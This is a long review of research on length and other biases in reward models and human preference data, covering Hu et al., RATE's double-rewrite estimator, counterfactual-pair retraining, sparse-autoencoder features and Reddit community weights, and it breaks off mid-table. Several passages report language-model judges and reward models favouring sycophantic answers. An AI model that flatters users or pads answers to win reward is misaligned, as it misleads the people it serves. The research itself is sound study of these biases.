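In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to split an answer's appeal into two parts, one independent of length and one dependent on it. The first, "desirability", covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. The second, "information mass", is the amount of information in the answer. They measured information mass with conditional entropy, which is low for repetitive text, and assumed that appeal increases with the sum of the two parts.

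In Hu and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4 answered 805 requests under various instructions, then judged those answers against its ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times were three times as long but contained no more information, and they won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won. When Hu and colleagues asked for detail without otherwise restricting quality, the longer answers had more information mass and won more often.

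The pasted answers are the clearest evidence that GPT-4 didn't simply reward word count, although a judge might also reject them because they look broken. The comparison between concise and detailed answers can't separate length from information, because both increased. GPT-4 was both the writer and the judge, which Hu and colleagues list as a limitation.

They then had 25 people who worked in technology or research, all with expertise in language models, judge three sets of answers. The "quality" instructions asked for detail, relevance and logic. In some comparisons, the opposing answer was GPT-4's ordinary one. In others, it came from the same 200-word band as the answer under test. The figures are win rates:

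| Instructions | People, ordinary opponent | GPT-4, ordinary opponent | GPT-4, length-controlled by regression | People, opponent of similar length | GPT-4, opponent of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

When people judged, the "quality" answers won 16.7 points more than an even split against ordinary opponents, but only 8.9 points more against opponents of similar length. Nearly half of their advantage therefore came from length or something that accompanies it, such as extra information.

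Hu and colleagues criticise the regression method because its results are far from people's judgements. For the "quality" answers, the regression gives 49.4% and people's judgements give 66.7%. This comparison is unfair because the regression estimates what would happen at equal length, while the people judged answers of different lengths. When it is compared, more reasonably, with people's judgements at similar length, the regression is still off by 9.5 points for the "quality" answers and 5.6 for the concise ones, but only 1.9 for the detailed ones. Matching answers by length seems more reliable here, though asking a model to write to a word limit may change more than the length.

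Longer answers also did better only up to a point. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4's win rate rose from 20.7% for answers of up to 200 words to 71.2% for answers of 600 to 800 words, then fell to 67.0% above 800. Someone who saw only a single correlation would read this as a preference for length and miss the decline.

### Removing length from a reward model

The same dispute affects how developers train reward models. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier attempts to remove length bias made reward models less accurate because they ignored cases where length legitimately matters. Fein and colleagues found that training against verbosity can produce the opposite bias, with reward models preferring concise wrong answers to correct ones. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing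 length bias, leaves open whether people's preferences are unrelated to length.

Penalising length can also move the problem to another attribute. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model to maximise a reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. When it was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

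They also prove that no metric calculated only on a fixed set of test texts can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. To tell these apart, researchers need to examine what a language model writes when it optimises the corrected score, and track several attributes at once. By this standard, a zero correlation between length and score on old Reddit comments isn't enough to show that a developer has fixed the preference model.

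### Weak correlations and useful features

People or models may still take an attribute into account when it correlates only weakly with preference. In Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, Oprea and Bâra (2026, *Preference learning in shades of gray*) found that preferred texts were only about three words longer than rejected ones on average. Preference had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with politeness markers.

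They then gave reward models four extra inputs and measured ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen preferred answer scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for their best model were:

| Inputs | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 |
| Text and length | 0.77 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 |
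| Text and all four | 0.84 |

Length and refusal both improved the predictions, even though preferred and rejected answers differed very little in average length and contained refusals almost equally often. One possible reason is that the predictive model could combine each feature with the meaning of the text. It could reward length after one kind of question and penalise it after another, leaving the average effect close to zero.

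Oprea and Bâra conclude that interactions between the features matter. The table only weakly supports this, because the four separate gains add up to 0.16 but the joint gain is only 0.10, so the features seem to duplicate some of each other's information. Sentiment and politeness were not among the four, so the experiment doesn't show that they help. It also measures how useful a feature is for prediction, and a feature can be useful for that without being something people value.

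### When choices reveal what people value

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out conditions under which the patterns in people's choices can be read as causes. Ideally, every possible pair of texts would have some chance of appearing in the data, but there are far too many texts for this. They therefore describe each text by a smaller set of attributes and make four assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | A problem in r/AskHistorians |
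|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the one the person would make if shown that pair | Readers vote on single comments, and researchers construct the pairs later |
| Unconfoundedness | Which texts people judge is unrelated to their tastes | Readers decide which threads to open |
| Latent sufficiency | The attributes include everything in the texts that affects people's choices | Factual accuracy isn't one of PrefPalette's 19 attributes |
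| Latent positivity | Every combination of attributes has some chance of occurring | A complete answer in 60 words is rare |

The paper's example of a failure of unconfoundedness is medical experts who ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A model trained on their ratings could learn to score jargon highly, although other people would have rated the same answers badly.

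To see how much it matters who rates which prompts, researchers simulated two groups of judges, one concerned with helpfulness and the other with harmlessness. When each group had rated only its own type of prompt, all three reward models tested were less than 55% accurate at predicting its choices on the other type. Mixing more of the other type into each group's training data improved the predictions. Reddit readers choose which threads to open, so an apparent preference for long answers may be mainly a preference of the people who open threads that attract long answers.

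The four assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and data from several settings can sometimes make up for the failure of one. But a larger sample of votes from the same forum wouldn't make readers open threads at random or supply answers that nobody writes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend that researchers deliberately vary the attributes of the texts they show people, instead of relying on combinations that happen to occur.

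## Changing one attribute at a time

A researcher can take one answer and produce a second version that differs only in one attribute, such as length. The preference model scores both versions, and people choose between them. If the longer version gets the higher score but most people choose the shorter one, the model's scores don't match people's preferences about length. Topic, expertise and posting time can't explain the mismatch, because both versions share them.

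Two such versions form a counterfactual pair. Language models have made these pairs easy to produce, but a model asked to change one attribute usually changes others too.

### The average treatment effect

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define a reward model's response to an attribute with a standard quantity from causal inference. Suppose every answer is either long or short. For a question X, let Y(1) be the long version of an answer and Y(0) the short version, identical in everything else. If R is the reward model's score, the average treatment effect (ATE) of length is:

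ATE = average of [R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

The average treatment effect (ATE) is the model's reliance on length, averaged over a set of answers, so it can hide differences between them. Lengthening a 60-word answer about town walls might raise its score by 0.5, while cutting a 900-word answer might not change its score. If 70% of the answers respond like the short one and 30% like the long one, the ATE is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35, which describes neither group. Reber and colleagues therefore also estimate the effect separately for answers that started long and answers that started short, and find that the two can differ substantially.

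Each answer in a dataset exists in only one version, so the data don't show how the same answer would score if it were longer or shorter. The simplest way to estimate the effect of length is to subtract the average score of the short answers from the average score of the long ones, which Reber and colleagues call the naive method. Like any correlation, this difference can be confounded.

### What a rewriter changes without being asked

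Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the missing versions, instructing it, for example, to make an answer longer "but change *nothing* else". GPT-4o generally changed the attribute as asked, but it also corrected nearly every typo.

One example is a film review that starts with a vowel and has typos in about 30% of its words. The reward model FsfairX scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a consonant but also fixed its spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. If we compared only these two scores, we would attribute the whole 2-point increase to the change of first letter.

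*RATE* solves this by rewriting the rewrite. When GPT-4o put the opening vowel back, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the vowel an effect of zero, which is surely right.

### Why rewriting twice cancels the error

Suppose part of the score depends on things the rewriter may change by accident, such as spelling, and call that part g. For an answer that was originally long, the two methods give:

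One rewrite: R(original) − R(shortened) = true effect + g(original) − g(shortened)

Two rewrites: R(lengthened again) − R(shortened) = true effect + g(lengthened again) − g(shortened)

In the first line, one answer has a person's spelling and the other has GPT-4o's. In the second, both answers have GPT-4o's spelling, so the two g terms are equal on average and cancel. For an originally short answer, the difference is R(lengthened) − R(shortened again). The RATE estimate of the ATE is the mean of these two-rewrite differences over all answers.

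Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under two assumptions:

- **The accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** GPT-4o must be as likely to fix typos when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one.
- **The accidental changes add to the score separately.** If a model penalised typos more in long answers than in short ones, the estimate would describe the effect of length in tidy answers, not in the originals.

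These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Reber and colleagues present the proof mainly as evidence that imperfect rewrites can work at all. *BiasReducer* (2026) handles the same problem differently for verbosity, by subtracting the effect of a matched control rewrite from the effect of the attribute rewrite. This should remove any effects the two rewrites share.

### Tests with a known answer

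To test RATE, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have an effect of about zero regardless of typos. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and varied the share of misspelled words. As the typos increased, the naive and single-rewrite estimates of the vowel's effect became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

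Another test used a classifier that judges whether a review is positive in place of the reward model. Its score shouldn't depend much on length. Reviews were then selected so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. As this link strengthened, the naive estimate changed sharply. The single-rewrite estimate started near zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate again remained stable.

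The method fails when an attribute doesn't apply to a text. GPT-4o produced phrases like "frustratingly square" when asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes more negative. It also sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. Reber and colleagues had to read the output and adjust their instructions, and they concede that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

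### Length bias in leading reward models

When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several top-performing reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the naive estimates, while the effect of sentiment was larger. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

The paper's examples show how this can happen. Eight of them are randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a dataset of Reddit explanations, scored by ArmoRM. With one rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. With two, it scores higher in five, and the average difference is only 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure ArmoRM's length bias, but in this sample most of the apparent effect of length came from the rewriting.

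The correction also matters when judging attempts to remove bias. The software company NCSOFT built a reward model to fix several biases in FsfairX, including its length bias. According to RATE, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started penalising complexity.

### Asking people about the same pairs

RATE measures only the reward model. In the comparison described earlier, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured both people and a reward model on five features, using the same double rewriting to make 100 pairs per feature.

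The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy, so that an answer could flatter the user by agreeing. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing. GPT-4o wrote all the answers. Three people judged each pair, with the option of calling it a tie, and the majority decided.

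Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these judgements with four open reward models, all trained on the same Skywork collection of preferences, and with three language models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model and the human majority choose differently

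A model can match people on skew and still disagree with them about individual pairs. If the model and the people each chose the flattering answer in half the pairs, but never in the same pair, their skews would be identical and miscalibration would be 100%. The reward models' skew for sycophancy was similar to people's, yet the models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs.

| Feature | Reward models chose the version with more of it | People chose it |
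|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| List formatting | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often than the models |

Overall miscalibration was 39.4%. People liked lists a great deal but disliked jargon and long answers, differences that are lost in the average correlations reported earlier (−0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model). The language-model judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time.

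Rewriting answers to change one attribute can reverse a correlational result, as it did for jargon. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. From this correlation alone, one would conclude that people slightly like jargon. But when jargon was the main difference between two answers, people chose the one with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. This is probably because jargon tends to come with expertise in ordinary data. The rewrites could also account for part of the gap, since the instructions asked for "advanced jargon" and many of the questions were everyday ones.

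The human figures are less reliable than they look. The 33.7% for length is 30 of the 89 pairs left after Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and split votes, which gives a 95% interval of about 24% to 44%. Their 71.9% agreement rate for length implies that all three judges agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs. Three people choosing at random between the two answers would all agree on about 22, or about 13 if they also chose "tie" a third of the time. So the judges leaned towards shorter answers overall but agreed little about which pairs had the better shorter answer. That inflates the miscalibration for length, because no model could reliably match majorities that might change with three new judges.

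### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used counterfactual pairs to retrain the reward models. They selected training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the models to prefer the chosen answer to the altered one, using 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature.

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. Miscalibration fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). For length, it fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0.

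Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before retraining, the models chose lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so training against these features moved the models' choices further from people's. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, but overcorrection is to be expected from this method because every new training pair penalizes the feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues already had human judgements showing that people liked lists, and could have used them to decide which features to train against.

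### How both findings about length can be true

RATE, by Reber and colleagues, found that a causal estimate of the length bias in leading reward models is much smaller than the naive estimate. Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE's procedure to compare reward models with people, and found that the models choose the longer answer nearly twice as often. These results are compatible because the models' bias can be smaller than the naive estimate and still be larger than people's.

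A 60.1% preference for longer answers is also a small effect. If the differences in score follow a normal distribution, lengthening an answer raises its score by about a quarter of a standard deviation of those differences. For a single model judging 100 pairs, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 70%, so the model could have almost no preference. The reward models were 10 points above an even split and people were 16 points below it, so more of the gap comes from people's dislike of the longer versions than from the models' preference for them.

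The two studies also used different reward models and different texts, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. Neither result is a good estimate of the size of length bias in today's reward models.

### "Longer" names several different changes

This method is hard to apply to the forum r/AskHistorians. The American Historical Association reports that answers by the forum's recognised specialists are often as long as undergraduate essays, and longer answers tend to get slightly more votes. But readers would probably like the long answer about town walls less if someone added 300 words of filler, and more if the 300 words were about artillery and came with two more sources.

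Adding filler and adding evidence both make the answer longer. A researcher who tested only filler would conclude that the forum dislikes length, but would conclude the opposite after testing only evidence.

Epidemiologists have a similar dispute about obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes an argument by Hernán and Taubman that people can lose the same amount of weight through exercise or liposuction, with different effects on mortality. They consider a claim about the effect of obesity too vague unless it specifies how the weight would change. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, the usual requirement is that differences between versions of an exposure don't meaningfully change its effect. Length on r/AskHistorians doesn't seem to meet this requirement.

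*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that such a strict standard would stop researchers from treating states like obesity or high blood pressure as causes, although epidemiology has studied them successfully. Similarly, it may be reasonable to say that length matters on a forum without listing every way to lengthen an answer. But a developer who wants a system to write longer answers has to decide how to lengthen them, because the system has to fill the extra space with something.

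A rewriter told to make an answer longer and change nothing else still has to choose what to add. Bharadwaj and colleagues wanted to test redundant wording, but in their printed example about the benefits of exercise, the longer version also recommends 30 minutes of jogging or cycling a day and mentions a stress hormone. In one of RATE's examples, the rewrite adds explanations to a bare list of the advantages of solid-state drives.

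Rewriting twice doesn't solve this problem. GPT-4o tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, so these changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. This violates RATE's first assumption, and the estimated effect of length then includes the effect of the facts.

*Text-Transport* (2023), a paper on the causal effects of language, estimates the natural effect of an attribute, which includes the effects of whatever usually comes with it. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) instead estimates the effect of the attribute alone, by giving the texts with and without it the same distribution of other content. On r/AskHistorians, the natural effect of length could be positive and the isolated effect negative. *Text-Transport* estimates natural effects because isolated ones can be hard to interpret. It gives the example of optimism, which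 nearly always comes with positive emotion, so it's unclear what optimism without positive emotion would be like. It's easier to imagine a 900-word answer with the content of a 60-word one, but few people on r/AskHistorians would write such an answer.

A study of AI tutoring suggests that the length of a reply and its content can be related to student understanding in opposite ways. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words in a tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding next, after accounting for concrete elaboration and emotional language. Concrete elaboration was associated with higher understanding. The study did not vary reply length experimentally, so students who were more confused may have received longer replies. It calls for experiments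 that vary length and elaboration separately.

### Separating words from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, separate length from content by using GPT-4o-mini to create two kinds of pairs. Some pairs have the same content but different lengths, produced by adding or removing filler, repeating sentences or paraphrasing. Others have similar lengths but different content, produced by removing details, elaborating or substituting information. A classifier then checked whether each edit had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

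Their approach assumes that an answer divides roughly into content and length, that one can be edited without changing the other, and that any preference between two answers of equal length reflects the quality of their content. The last assumption is the most questionable, since two equally long answers can also differ in tone.

To detect length bias, Kim and colleagues looked for preference flips. A preference flips if, for example, a reward model scores answer A above answer B, but a shorter version of A with the same content scores below B. They called a pair length-biased if more than half of its same-content edits caused a flip, which was true of 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%).

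This doesn't mean that length decides nearly half of all preferences, because Kim and colleagues included only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. They also rewrote each answer once, without RATE's correction, and their edits included paraphrasing and format changes. Some flips could therefore come from the new wording or layout, especially when A and B started with nearly equal scores.

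They then retrained a reward model on the flipped pairs, with the labels reversed, and on equal-length pairs in which one answer had worse content. They tested it on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. The original model had usually chosen the longer answer. The retrained model no longer favoured length in these cases, but it did no better than guessing, so it still couldn't recognise when a short answer was better. The model's average accuracy on the first version of RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, but the original model had little general ability for the retraining to damage.

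The results were stronger when Kim and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model. Using the retrained reward model instead of the original made the answers about 45% shorter and raised their length-controlled win rate against a fixed opponent from 19.0% to 37.2%.

No people judged the edited pairs. Kim and colleagues assumed that filler adds no value and trained the model accordingly. Their rule about what a model should reward is sensible for a general-purpose assistant, but it doesn't show what a particular community likes. Readers of a humour forum, for example, might find a story funny because it is long-winded.

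*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain a reward model's preferences, using feedback from counterfactual tests, and then looks for biases in the explanations, so researchers don't have to choose the attributes in advance. This could help replace a broad label like "length" with a more specific one, but this method, too, describes the reward model rather than any group of people.

### Pairs judged by a community

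Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited crowd workers in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific to judge the pairs for length, lists, jargon and sycophancy. Each worker judged at most three pairs per study. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions required specialist knowledge. The finding that people chose the longer answer 33.7% of the time therefore applies to paid workers comparing chatbot answers to general questions. It may not apply to readers of r/AskHistorians, who have chosen to visit a forum full of essays.

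Tastes in length seem to vary from person to person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that PRISM participants who asked for shorter answers tended to give less weight to length. The link held even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations, so it isn't just a reaction to the answers being rated.

No study seems to have shown single-attribute pairs to members of different communities and recorded their choices. In the closest study, ValueScope, Park and colleagues had a language model rewrite comments from 13 subreddits at five levels of one attribute, such as formality or verbosity, and discarded a third of the rewrites for poor quality. In one illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises a comment's predicted net votes from 2 to 5. Annotators familiar with the topics checked a sample of the rewrites for fluency and content, but they didn't say which versions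 they preferred.

A model trained on real Reddit votes predicted the votes on the rewrites. It picked the more popular of two real comments 73.9% of the time. It can learn the same confounds as any other preference model, so the rewrites test what the model has learned, and a community could react to them quite differently.

Other studies used suitable judges but did not vary one attribute at a time. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers chose the version intended to be better 66.9% of the time, but the versions differed in overall quality. Zhang and colleagues recorded the choices of people in five countries between answers that differed in many ways.

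Li and colleagues trained PrefPalette's attribute predictors on rewritten Reddit comments, which already provide much of the material for a community test. Researchers could show some of these comments to regular readers of each forum, with vote counts hidden. If readers chose one version 60% of the time, about 194 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

Two sets of that size would be best for r/AskHistorians, one in which the longer answer adds only filler and one in which it adds sourced evidence. PrefPalette could then score the same pairs. If readers rejected the filler but PrefPalette scored it highly, the model would have learned to reward length on a forum where readers wanted evidence.

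## Comparing weights between communities

Suppose readers of r/AskHistorians took part in such a test and preferred longer answers that added sourced evidence. Those readers would value evidence, but so might almost anyone who asks a question. To show that a weight is specific to one community, researchers have to compare it with the weight in another community and work out whether any difference comes from the people or from the texts they judged.

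### Finding attributes in the data

Li and colleagues chose PrefPalette's 19 attributes in advance. Movva and colleagues instead extracted attributes from seven preference datasets in three steps, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

The researchers first describe how the two answers in a pair differ. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. People can't interpret the individual numbers in the result, so the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that summarises each difference with 32 new numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the difference from them. On average, only about four of the 32 features can be non-zero for any one pair. This limit encourages the network to learn features that each capture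 one recurring kind of difference, such as one answer using emojis and the other not. A feature is positive when answer A has more of the quality it captures and negative when answer B does.

In the second step, GPT-5 puts each feature into words by reading five pairs with a large value of the feature and describing what sets the two answers apart. Using only this description, a smaller model then marks which answer fits it better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep a description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature.

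About 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical dataset. But the mean correlation was 0.33, which means many descriptions capture only part of what a feature responds to. In the Reddit data, a feature described as long, detailed explanations or personal anecdotes raises a comment's win rate by 29 points, while one described as detailed, multi-sentence responses with explanations lowers it by 10 points. A reader could not predict this difference from the descriptions. Movva and colleagues recommend reading example pairs before drawing conclusions.

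The third step is a logistic regression on people's choices, with a separate regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

The coefficient β measures how well the feature predicts choices between answers of the same length. Movva and colleagues also convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more often an answer should win if it has more of the feature than the other answer. The optional control for length prevents the method from showing whether a community values length itself, but without it, features that resemble length appear among the strongest preferences.

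### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. A measurable preference is an attribute that varies between the texts people compare, so their choices could reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is an attribute that predicts which text they chose. The first two steps find measurable preferences without using anyone's choices, and the regression finds the expressed ones.

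In 11% of the Reddit pairs, the comments differed in whether they gave cautionary or corrective advice, so a preference for such advice could have been measured, but this difference had no effect on the win rate. Of the 25 described features, 12 predicted Reddit votes, compared with 29 of 31 in Community Alignment, the dataset from five countries. Community Alignment is the largest dataset in the study, so smaller effects can reach statistical significance there, and the gap doesn't show that Reddit users care about fewer things.

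Moderators delete jokes from r/AskHistorians, so readers' preferences about jokes can barely be measured there. If a model gives humour a low weight in r/AskHistorians and a high weight in r/humor, the difference is not evidence that the two groups of readers have different senses of humour.

The way researchers produce the answers also affects what they can measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were both told to start conversations about values, but the answers in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would discuss a subject like abortion. The answers in Community Alignment differed in content, such as whether they raised environmental issues or offered practical steps. Movva and colleagues think the likely reason is that only Community Alignment's answers came from a prompt that asked for diverse values.

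### Preferences that change sign

Each dataset has its own features, so Movva and colleagues chose a common list of general attributes to compare the datasets. They had a language model judge which answer had more of each attribute in 10,000 random pairs per dataset, then ran the same regression on the results.

The weights of several attributes changed sign between communities. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues. Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured an informal tone, which was the attribute PRISM's participants disliked most. Reddit users liked text that took a critical stance and stressed harms, while Community Alignment's annotators disliked it.

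The features that the method found separately in each dataset give an idea of the sizes:

| Dataset | Attribute | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Reddit | A joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3 points |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
| PRISM | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
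| Chatbot Arena | Refusing the user's request | −31 points |

Reddit's preference for jokes is only 3 points, so the change of sign is more striking than the size of the effect. The effects for refusals are much larger. Movva and colleagues read the Chatbot Arena pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and found that one answer usually refused a toxic request correctly, but users nearly always chose the other. HH-RLHF's annotators tended to prefer the refusal. A developer who combines the two datasets, as is common, could get a weight on refusal that describes neither group.

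They also showed that these choices affect what a model learns. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena data was right on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would get 25%. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and retrained the model, it was right on 46.2%. Its accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark didn't change significantly.

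### Checking the features

Movva and colleagues tested whether their features capture most of what makes people's choices predictable. They compared a regression on the features with a reward model fine-tuned on the full text, using ROC-AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. The regression averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average across five datasets, the regression achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing, with 93% on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. On Reddit, where the scores were 0.717 and 0.833, it achieved about 65%.

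This is a good result for a method that uses about four numbers per pair. But the regression uses the features' values, not their descriptions, so it would predict choices equally well even if every description were wrong.

A second check does test the descriptions, using written explanations that some of Community Alignment's annotators gave for their choices and that the method never used. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether an annotator's explanation mentioned any of the pair's active features, meaning those with non-zero values. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The descriptions evidently relate to people's reasons, although the one-third match rate for inactive features suggests that the judge was lenient.

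The judge also had instructions to ignore direction, so an annotator praising an answer for discussing AI counted as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The check is therefore evidence that the method finds the right subjects, but not that it gets the signs right, which matters because the comparison between datasets is largely about signs.

### The people, the questions and the answers

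It is tempting to conclude that Reddit users like jokes and paid annotators don't. But the datasets differ in more than who did the judging. Movva and colleagues write the probability of any record in a preference dataset as a product of three parts:

P(question) × P(two answers, given the question) × P(choice, given the question and answers)

Only the third part describes people's preferences. If two communities have different weights, the cause could be any of the three parts, and Reddit differs from HH-RLHF in all of them. Reddit users write comments for an audience, and some are good at being funny. The jokes in HH-RLHF come from an early chatbot talking to someone who may have wanted help. The same person could upvote a joke on Reddit and reject one from the chatbot.

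Sustainability is an example of how the answers can produce a misleading weight. Mentioning it lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points in Community Alignment, one of the largest effects in that dataset. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted to build a first website and got advice about web hosts that use renewable energy. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The same annotators might well produce a positive weight in a dataset of questions about reducing household emissions.

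The cleanest way to compare two communities is to have both judge the same pairs, which fixes the first two parts. Community Alignment comes closer to this than most datasets because many of its annotators judged shared questions. Movva and colleagues tested whether each feature's coefficient varied with the annotators' country, age, gender, education or politics. They checked whether a regression with a separate coefficient for each group fitted significantly better than one with a single coefficient for everyone. The coefficient for sustainability differed between political groups, for example, and the coefficient for traditional, cautious choices that respect authority differed between countries.

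These comparisons include p-values but not the size of the differences between groups. With so much data, a tiny difference can have a very small p-value. Some annotators also wrote their own questions, so part of the difference between groups could still come from what they asked.

### Disagreement within a community

A single weight for a community also hides differences between its members. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate these differences with a random-slopes model. In an ordinary regression, a feature has one coefficient, or slope, for everyone. In a random-slopes model, each annotator has their own, and the slopes follow a normal distribution:

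slope for annotator a ~ Normal(β, τ²)

Here β is the average of the annotators' slopes and τ is the standard deviation of those slopes. The method estimates each annotator's slope and then allows for the error in those estimates, so that τ reflects real differences between annotators rather than noise.

The most divisive feature was writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Its average slope was −0.37, so annotators generally preferred lists, but τ was 0.42, nearly twice as large as for any other feature. Zero is 0.37 / 0.42 = 0.88 standard deviations above the average, so if the slopes are normally distributed, about 19% of annotators would have a positive slope. This is close to Movva and colleagues' estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. For sustainability, the average was −0.28 and τ was 0.22, so about 10% of annotators would have a positive slope.

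These estimates seem fairly stable. When the researchers split the annotators into two halves and ranked the features by τ in each, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77. But knowing a person's slope improves prediction only slightly. When the model learned how an annotator felt about paragraphs and lists from 16 of their conversations, its ROC-AUC on their other choices improved by about 1.1%.

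An average can be far from what any member of a community wants. Suppose 60% of a forum's readers have a slope of +0.3 on length and the other 40% have a slope of −0.3. The average is:

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = 0.06

This average makes the forum seem almost indifferent to length, although every reader has a clear preference. A forum where every reader has a slope of 0.06 would have the same average. If the proportions were reversed, the average would be −0.06, so two forums could have weights of opposite sign even though 80% of their readers could be matched with someone of the same taste on the other forum. The standard deviation of the slopes would show the disagreement between readers. It is 0.29 in the divided forum and zero in the uniform one.

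Researchers can't calculate this standard deviation for r/AskHistorians, because Reddit publishes vote totals but not individual votes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their work on Reddit assumes each community has uniform preferences. PrefPalette's weights depend on the same vote totals.

### A placebo test with the wrong community

Kumar and colleagues trained a language model on Reddit votes, with the subreddit's name placed before each question so that the model could learn to answer differently for r/Conservative and r/askliberal. They also trained a version without the names, to check how much of any improvement came from something other than the names. GPT-4 then read pairs of answers and judged which would get more upvotes in the given subreddit.

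The version with the right subreddit name beat the version without names in all five topic areas. But a name might help for reasons unrelated to the particular community, so the researchers also gave the model the name of a random subreddit from the same topic area and compared its answers with those it gave under the right name.

| Topic area | Right name beats no name | Right name beats random name | Share of the advantage removed by a random name |
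|---|---|---|---|
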